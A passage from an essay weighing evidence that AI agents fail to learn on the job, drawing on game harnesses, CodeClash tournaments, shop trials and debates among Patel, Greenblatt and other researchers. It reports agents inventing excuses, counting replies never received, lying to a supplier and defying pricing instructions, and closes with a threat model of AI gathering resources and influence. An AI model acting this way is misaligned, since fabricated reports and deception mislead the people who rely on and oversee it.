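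Still, this is the right kind of comparison, because each model played both with and without the files. If the result holds up, how much an agent gains from its notes depends on its weights, and Anthropic's training has increased that gain. The result may not carry over to other work. Fable 5.1, a later version, made about half as much money as Opus 5 in Vending-Bench 2, where both could take notes.

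### A card game that was not in the training data

Players have written about the original Slay the Spire for years, so a model may know good strategies before its first game. Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, with new characters and cards that the models of the time could not have read about. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes an attempt that month by an enthusiast who had spent more than 200 hours on the first game. The attempt took one evening and $100 of model use.

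The harness gave Claude everything a player would see, as text, so poor vision could not have caused its mistakes. Claude had one set of notes for the current game and another that carried over to later games. It played four games as a new character, the Necrobinder, first with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then with Opus 4.6, and never beat the boss at the end of the first act.

The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion called Osty, which absorbs damage and makes one of the character's attacks stronger, so building up Osty's health is the key to both defence and attack. The game described this in plain English on every turn, but Claude never worked it out in four games. Claude also kept changing its mind about when a delayed attack called doom would take effect. It could have noted that it was unsure and watched what happened, but it never did.

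The simplest lesson, that a declined card offer stays listed on the reward screen, came up dozens of times. After each battle the game offers three new cards. Claude would decline them all, return to the reward screen, and mistake the same offer for a second reward. It would then open the offer, find the same three cards, and make up a reason why they were there again. Few tests repeat a situation so exactly. A person would learn this after one occurrence, but Claude did no better on later occasions than on the first.

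The notes varied in quality. Opus 4.6 recorded enemies' attack patterns accurately enough to be useful later. Sonnet 4.6 wrote comments such as "I used this on turn 3. Perfect decision.", which are useless in any other game. Sonnet also mentioned special items it owned, and Opus later read these notes and mistook the items for its own.

Opus 4.6 did better as the Ironclad, a character from the first game, and got well into the second act. There it met a new boss that starts a countdown and gives the player cards to delay it. Opus let the countdown run to see what would happen at zero, and died in four turns. The difference in results between the characters suggests that much of what looked like skill was prior knowledge, although the Ironclad is also simpler to play. We can't tell whether the notes helped from four games with two models, especially since Claude never played without them.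 Both models also predate Fable 5.

### One codebase, fifteen rounds

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tests agents whose only memory from one round to the next is a codebase, the collection of files that make up a program. Two agents each write a program to play a game such as poker or a simulated tank battle. The programs play each other, and the test software copies the results into both codebases. The agents then have up to 30 turns to improve their programs before the next round. A tournament lasts 15 rounds. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments in six games, a total of 25,200 rounds.

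This test gives agents related tasks in sequence, quick feedback and many repeated runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best record, winning 69.9% of its tournaments. Its chances of winning improved as the rounds went on, while GPT-5's declined. Such changes are hard to interpret because each agent's score depends on its opponent. If two evenly matched agents improve equally, both keep winning half their rounds and seem to have learned nothing.

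Yang and colleagues found that models rarely recovered from defeats. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of rounds after a loss and fewer than 15% after five losses in a row. They take this as a sign that models can't reconsider a failing strategy. The drop after a single loss is weaker evidence than it looks. A hypothetical model that never improved its programs might win 92% of its rounds in three quarters of its tournaments and 8% in the rest. It would win 71% of rounds overall but only about 25% of rounds after a loss, because most of its losses would come in the tournaments where it was outmatched.

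The agents' behaviour during the tournaments is stronger evidence. They made up reasons for their defeats and changed their code without checking whether the changes helped. In an extra experiment with one of the games, they could also read the opponent's code from the previous round. Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 read it in only 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. With ten tournaments for each pair of models, these changes may be due to chance, but reading the opponent's code did not guarantee a higher win rate.

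Yang and colleagues also measured progress against opponents that stay the same. Models worked their way up a ranking of programs written by people, keeping their codebase from one opponent to the next. No model reached the top. Most attempts ended when a model had won enough rounds against an opponent but lost the last one, which it also had to win. In a separate match against an expert's program, Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds.

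The codebases also grew messier and more repetitive during the tournaments, much as the AI Village's handbook did. CodeClash could measure the effect of this by giving some agents a fresh copy of the original code before every round, with all the past results but none of their own earlier work. If those agents won as often as the others, the code that the others kept between rounds would have been no use as a memory.

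## Whether these cases show a learning bottleneck

Agents in CodeClash made up reasons for their defeats and rarely recovered after losing. Similar behaviour in games, shops and offices has led some people to make the much broader claim that inability to learn on the job limits AI agents more than any weakness in reasoning. If this learning-bottleneck claim is right, then however good agents get at single tasks, they will stay poor long-term employees until developers find a better way for them to learn.

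### Teaching the saxophone by letter

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that there is a learning bottleneck in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than 100 hours building tools for the show that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models' work five out of ten, which impressed him, but they did not get better with practice, as his human editors had. The editors had noticed small things for themselves and thought about what the audience liked. Patel wrote that "the reason humans are so useful is not mainly their raw intelligence."

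Patel imagines teaching the saxophone entirely through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that attempt fails, the teacher improves the notes for another student. No child would learn this way, however good the notes became, but Patel thinks it is the only way users can teach language models.

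He acknowledged that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, paragraph by paragraph, its first suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. That understanding was gone by the end of the session. He didn't think compacting the session into a summary would preserve it, because Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together when the summary left out the reason for it. He also didn't favour training the model further on each small task, since his editors had become good without anyone building a training programme for every part of their work.

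Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences as well as a human editor would.

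Most of the lessons that agents lost in the shops would each fit in one sentence, unlike the skill of playing the saxophone, which is very hard to put into words. Luna's handbook contained good written instructions, but Luna did not open it. Some failures did involve skills that, like the saxophone, are hard to teach in writing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro finally wrote down that its tools were not under attack, the correct note did not improve its clicking. Patel allowed for this difference and expected summaries to work better in software engineering, which is mostly text, than elsewhere.

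### The argument in five premises

For the agents' failures to show a learning bottleneck, all of these statements have to be true:

1. The agents had experience that could have improved their work.
2. They did not improve.
3. The cause was inability to learn, and not poor vision, a trained disposition or bad tools.
4. Better models, longer context windows and notes will not remove the problem.
5. Most valuable work needs learning of this kind.

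The agents running shops had experience to learn from. A customer explained to Claudius why its discounts made no sense, and Luna logged six late arrivals by the same employee. The evidence from the games is less clear, since Fable 5 may never have seen the way across the Pokémon Crystal route where it kept failing. In the AI Village, what an agent learned from running an online shop may have been little use in a chess tournament.

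The agents did sometimes improve. Opus 4.7 lost to its rival in Pokémon, then bought healing items and won. Opus 4.5 wrote directions and followed them. The small model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested solved many more tasks when it could see its earlier attempts. The cases therefore support only the claim that improvement is unreliable. Agents tend to improve while the evidence is still in the context window, or when they happen to have a correct note open. This can still support the argument for a learning bottleneck, because an agent running a shop is not much use if it remembers the delivery charge only in some weeks.

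The cause is harder to establish. One test is to ask whether a perfect memory would have prevented the failure. It would not have stopped Andon Labs' vending agents from giving discounts, since they did so despite a standing instruction not to, and it would not have brought more customers into the Stockholm café. At Mt. Moon, Sonnet 3.7 did remember its conclusion, but the conclusion was false. A perfect memory would probably have got Luna to the warning stage months earlier, though it might not have made Luna less lenient.

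The strongest evidence of an inability to learn comes from a minor case, in which Claude kept misreading the reward screen in Slay the Spire 2. Neither poor vision nor a wish to please can explain this. But the evidence comes from one evening of play with models that Anthropic has since replaced.

A defender of the bottleneck claim can answer that learning is more than memory, and that an agent that keeps giving in after repeated losses has failed to learn even if it forgets nothing. Patel's idea of learning includes people questioning their own failures. Under this wider definition, Claudius's discounts count as evidence, but the claim becomes harder to test because almost any persistent fault is a failure to learn.

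### Failures that need no history

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that for most useful tasks "learning on the job" was not what held AIs back. Agents at the time could not match what a human programmer does in three hours. Greenblatt thought this was usually because they were bad agents or were confused. A three-hour job gives an employee much less time to learn from experience than a year in an office, so failure at one usually needs another explanation. He said Patel's podcast work might be an exception.

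Agents have improved a lot since then, but they still fail at single tasks. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a test that the foundation behind the OpenClaw agent software published in November 2026. Agents receive 100 everyday tasks as short requests, in a realistic clutter of emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. On average, even agents that run on the leading models fail to fully complete four in ten tasks.

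If each task starts afresh, as in most benchmarks, the agents never had months of experience to forget. Still, the test's short requests may offer some support for Patel's side. An employee who had used the same files for a year would know which receipts matter and what the boss means by "the usual report". Part of the missing 40% may be due to the agents' lack of this familiarity, but a test of separate tasks can't show how much.

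### Who learns when a new model succeeds

Better models have already helped, which is the best reply to the claim that they will not. Claude has finished Pokémon Red, and the best scores in Vending-Bench 2 have kept rising, although the models' weights stayed fixed during every run.

Those who see a learning bottleneck reply that the developers did the learning in these cases. Anthropic trained a new model, Zhang rewrote the Gemini harness, and Andon Labs gave its shopkeeper better software. They are right that these improvements do not show that agents learn, but the improvements do show that many of the agents' failures could be fixed in other ways.

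Whether it matters who does the learning depends on the lesson. Some lessons are useful almost everywhere, such as looking up a wholesale price before quoting one. A developer can train these into the next model, so that every shop's agent has them. Others apply only in one place, such as that a certain wholesaler adds $15 to each order or that a certain clerk is usually late on Mondays. No new model from Anthropic or Google will include these facts, so the agent has to learn them itself or rely on a person to supply them.

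People can write such facts into a harness, but their time costs money. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone takes 20 hours to adapt a harness to one small job, and the agent then saves ten minutes each time it does the job. It takes 120 uses to recover the time spent. That is fine for a weekly report in a large company, but far too many for the hundreds of small office habits that come up only a few times a year. A new employee picks up most of those without anyone planning it.

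Longer context windows alone do not seem to be enough for agents to learn from experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat itself once its history grew long, and GPT-4o mini ran its vending machine worse with a larger window. Notes have worked better, and Anthropic's Slay the Spire test suggests that training can increase how much a model gains from them. If so, agents can learn more from experience than earlier agents did, even if their weights stay fixed during the work.

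Knowledge from training may also be mistaken for this kind of learning, as Fable 5's slower progress in an unfamiliar fan-made Pokémon game suggests. A job at a particular company is more like that game than like FireRed, though most companies use familiar tools such as email and spreadsheets.

### Learning from fewer examples

Greenblatt disputes Patel's view that further training is too unlike human learning to replace it. On Greenblatt's account, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning does much the same. AIs are worse at it for two reasons, and Greenblatt regards both as matters of degree that are improving:

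- Self-verification is the ability to judge one's own work correctly, even while trying to make it look good. DeepSeek-V3.2 lacked it in the AI Village, where it rated its own work highly on the strength of comments that nobody had posted.
- Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. It matters most when feedback is rare, as it is in a small shop.

Suppose a training method needs 1,000 examples of a costly mistake before a model reliably avoids it, and one shop supplies one example a week. The model would need about 19 years of that shop's experience. If 1,000 shops ran copies of the model and the developer pooled their records, one week would be enough. In his essay, Patel makes a similar point about copies that share what they learn, and expects that one AI could in effect learn every job in the world at once. But pooling helps only with mistakes the shops have in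 common, so it teaches a model very little about one wholesaler's delivery charge.

Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain performs about 3×10²³ operations in a lifetime. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is more than 300 times as large. If an AI could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people, using about as much computing as a brain, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. So AIs either learn much less from each example than people do or need far more computing to learn as much.

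Greenblatt's forecast does not depend on AIs closing that gap soon. AIs could make up for poor sample efficiency with far more data than any person sees, practice tasks they construct for themselves, and large amounts of computing where feedback is scarce. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as well as the best people do. On that view, weak learning slows agents down in many jobs but doesn't stop them from automating AI research, which matters most for further progress.

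### What Patel changed his mind about

Seventeen months after the saxophone essay, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects automated research to then make so much progress in one year that AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field will follow soon after.

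AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. He accepts that AI has advanced fastest where a proof or counterexample is easy to check. He argues that AI research is also easy to check, because a lab can measure whether a new recipe trains a better model without needing an elegant theory of why it works. He also cites signs that the process has begun, including Anthropic's report that by August Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

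Readers objected, and eleven days later Patel (2026) discussed their comments with his general manager, Max Farrens, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader doubted that Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Patel replied that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this does "impair their productivity". He said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and that AIs were still worse than people at almost everything.

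Patel still holds his 2025 view of agents, but he has changed his estimate of how long the weakness will last. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models and estimated that researchers would need until 2032. Now he expects narrow AIs that are very good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce systems that are as generally capable as people. Those systems could presumably learn a job.

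A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had made nearly the same argument in a comment on the 2025 essay. The commenter agreed with Patel about almost everything except the date for continual learning, which they expected in 2028. They argued that once AIs write code better than any person, discoveries that feel as if they belong in 2032 will arrive in 2028.

Patel also discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who pointed out that a lab has to define a measure before its AIs can improve on it. In his reply, he proposes measuring learning itself by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. People master new games quickly, and he calls this one of the main ways they differ from current AIs. Hu's run of Fable 5 on the fan-made Pokémon game is a small early test of this kind. But agents may soon do much better at games without getting much closer to doing ordinary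 jobs. In November, Patel hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil expects AIs that can beat any game on the Steam store by next year, but thinks full automation of work is as likely to come after 2040 as before.

Patel's production team now uses an agent for some of its work. In a sponsor's message accompanying a September episode, he says that when his editor posts a rough cut, an agent called Grok Bot opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. He was advertising the product, so this is weak evidence of how well it works. The arrangement fits the view he still holds, since the agent handles a well-defined step and the editor makes the cut.

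### What researchers at AI companies think is missing

Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation the agent has to keep updating. They call synthetic data, or artificially generated training material, "a big mistake". Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

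The shops offer some support for the big world hypothesis, since Luna could not have learned from any training before the opening which clerk would be late. But an agent can stay up to date without changing its weights. Mona would have known what supplies the café had if it had seen a stock count with every order. The hypothesis is therefore a strong reason to want some kind of continual learning, but a weaker reason to want the kind Oak Lab is building.

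Other researchers see continual learning less as a missing part than as faster ordinary training. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel interviews three of them: John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer at Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, a platform for training models. According to 张's Chinese news report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, they expect the time between model releases to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, and think continual learning will be solved by then.

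O'Neill gave an existing example, the Composer model from the coding company Cursor. Every five hours, developers run a new version through an internal test, release it if it is better, and discard it otherwise. This works when thousands of programmers use the same model and their lessons overlap.

The same method has problems when it is used to teach a model one company's business through many small updates. According to 张, O'Neill said that after several hundred updates the model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. A shop's agent that received one small update an hour would reach 300 in less than two weeks. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so the model forgets less but also learns little that is new. Millidge said that companies eventually start again with a new base model because of a general tension between staying able to learn and staying stable. Sutton,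 by contrast, calls such forgetting "totally curable".

Patel also asked the three what the most likely reason would be if there had been no superintelligence explosion by 2036. Schulman pointed to poor judgement. New models impress people at first and later seem dull, and he thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect. Millidge thought that AIs might excel at every benchmark without ever closing the gap to real-world performance. O'Neill asked how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on the same chips. Only O'Neill's answer is directly about learning, although models may come to seem dull partly because they don't improve with use.

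All these researchers have companies that would gain if their forecasts came true, which is a reason to give the forecasts less weight than the technical problem the researchers agree on. Frequent small updates to one model's weights do not yet work well for long.

### Work that people can check

The experiments offer the least evidence on the premise that most valuable work needs learning on the job, because nobody chose shops and games as a sample of the economy. Recent results in research give a better idea. Solving a Millennium Prize problem is extremely valuable work, and 88 hours is less than four days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They complete 79% of tasks that involve checking on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for the software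 that serves models to users. The agents do a lot of useful work even though their weights don't change between tasks.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less impressed by such figures, because most of them come from tasks with an easy check for success. They see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes their CRUX project, which had leading agents do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. According to 张, O'Neill similarly distinguishes research with a clear measure to improve from research whose goal nobody can state in advance.

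A gap of this kind differs from a learning bottleneck. An agent could write a poor paper because training gave it poor scientific taste, and it might write the next one just as poorly even if it remembered every word of the reviews. But the two are connected. On a checkable task, an agent can make 1,000 attempts and let a program pick out the one that works, so it needs to remember very little between attempts. Opus 5 searched for counterexamples in the AI Village in roughly this way. On an open-ended task, people judge the work late and perhaps only once, so the agent has to learn a lot from a few examples, which Greenblatt named as one of the two things AIs do badly.

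Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than a lack of capability does. Patel had rejected a version of this view in 2025, when he wrote that stodgy managers were not the reason large companies had failed to transform their work with AI. The store and the café modestly support his view, because Andon Labs let agents choose stock, hire staff and set prices, and both businesses still lost money. But these cases can't show how a less forgetful agent would do in a bank or hospital, where regulations and colleagues' habits matter far more.

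Patel, Tadepalli and Lambert also disagree about whether success in checkable work will carry over to other work. Patel expects better AI researchers to produce AIs that are better at everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the figures on faster research at Anthropic cover only AI research. Expertise in every field may depend on collecting data outside AI research, which research skill does not necessarily speed up. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, and thinks this will make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature".

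Tadepalli's point about data applies fairly strongly to what shopkeepers need to learn. Recording how one store's customers behave over six months takes six months. A simulated year, such as the one in Vending-Bench 2, runs much faster, but an agent can learn from it only what the simulation's designers put into it.

### Money, contacts and know-how

Some AI risks involve an AI gathering resources over a long period to pursue aims its developers did not intend. The shops and the AI Village are small tests of whether agents can gather resources at all. Money, contacts and know-how depend on memory in different ways.

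An agent can't easily forget how much money it has, because the bank keeps the balance and the harness can show it at every step. It does forget the reasons behind a price, or the promise it made to a customer last week. The results so far are poor. Every online business in Andon Labs' November test lost money, and even the best model in Vending-Bench 2 earned far less than Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could.

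Contacts are harder, because other people remember too. A wholesaler will remember a broken promise after the agent's summary has dropped it, and a journalist who has tricked a shopkeeper can try another trick the next day. Agents have also lost track of whom they know. In the AI Village, o3's contact list was imaginary, and DeepSeek-V3.2 counted some replies it had never received. An AI that needed allies for a long plan would have to do far better, because real allies would soon notice if its account of their dealings was wrong.

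Know-how lasts best when an agent puts it into a program, as Opus 5 did to avoid repeating its mathematical results, but a program can't hold everything a business learns.

The longer a plan runs, the more chances an agent has to go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each week brings a 5% risk of a serious false belief that nobody corrects, such as Sonnet 3.7's at Mt. Moon. The agent would then have about a 26% chance of getting through six months without one. If the weekly risk were 1%, that chance would be about 77%. A single false belief need not ruin a plan, but this example may help explain why an agent that seems dependable for a day can be very unreliable over half a year, and why a moderate gain in weekly reliability can greatly change the long-run result.

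Agents like those in the 2025 and 2026 trials therefore seem unlikely to build up influence gradually on their own, particularly among people who notice their mistakes and exploit them. This does not mean that such agents cannot gain influence at all.

Agents may not have to build up resources slowly. Andon Labs supplied Luna's $100,000 and its lease. A human partner could also do much of the remembering for an agent, as Zhang did by putting the lessons of Gemini's first Pokémon run into its harness. If a company gives its agents access to its accounts, customers and code, they have some influence from the first day without having learned anything.

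An AI could also gain influence through short, checkable work, where agents are strongest. Patel now expects this to happen through AI research. An AI could make itself indispensable there without remembering details such as a wholesaler's delivery charge. It also wouldn't need a good memory to do harm quickly. Opus 5.5 was lying to a supplier within the first week of its simulated year.

Agents' failure to learn from experience may not last either. In his 2025 essay, Patel expected plenty of warning before AI could learn continually as well as a person does, because companies would release a flawed early version first. He now expects AI research to soon fit several years of progress into one, which would make that warning much shorter.
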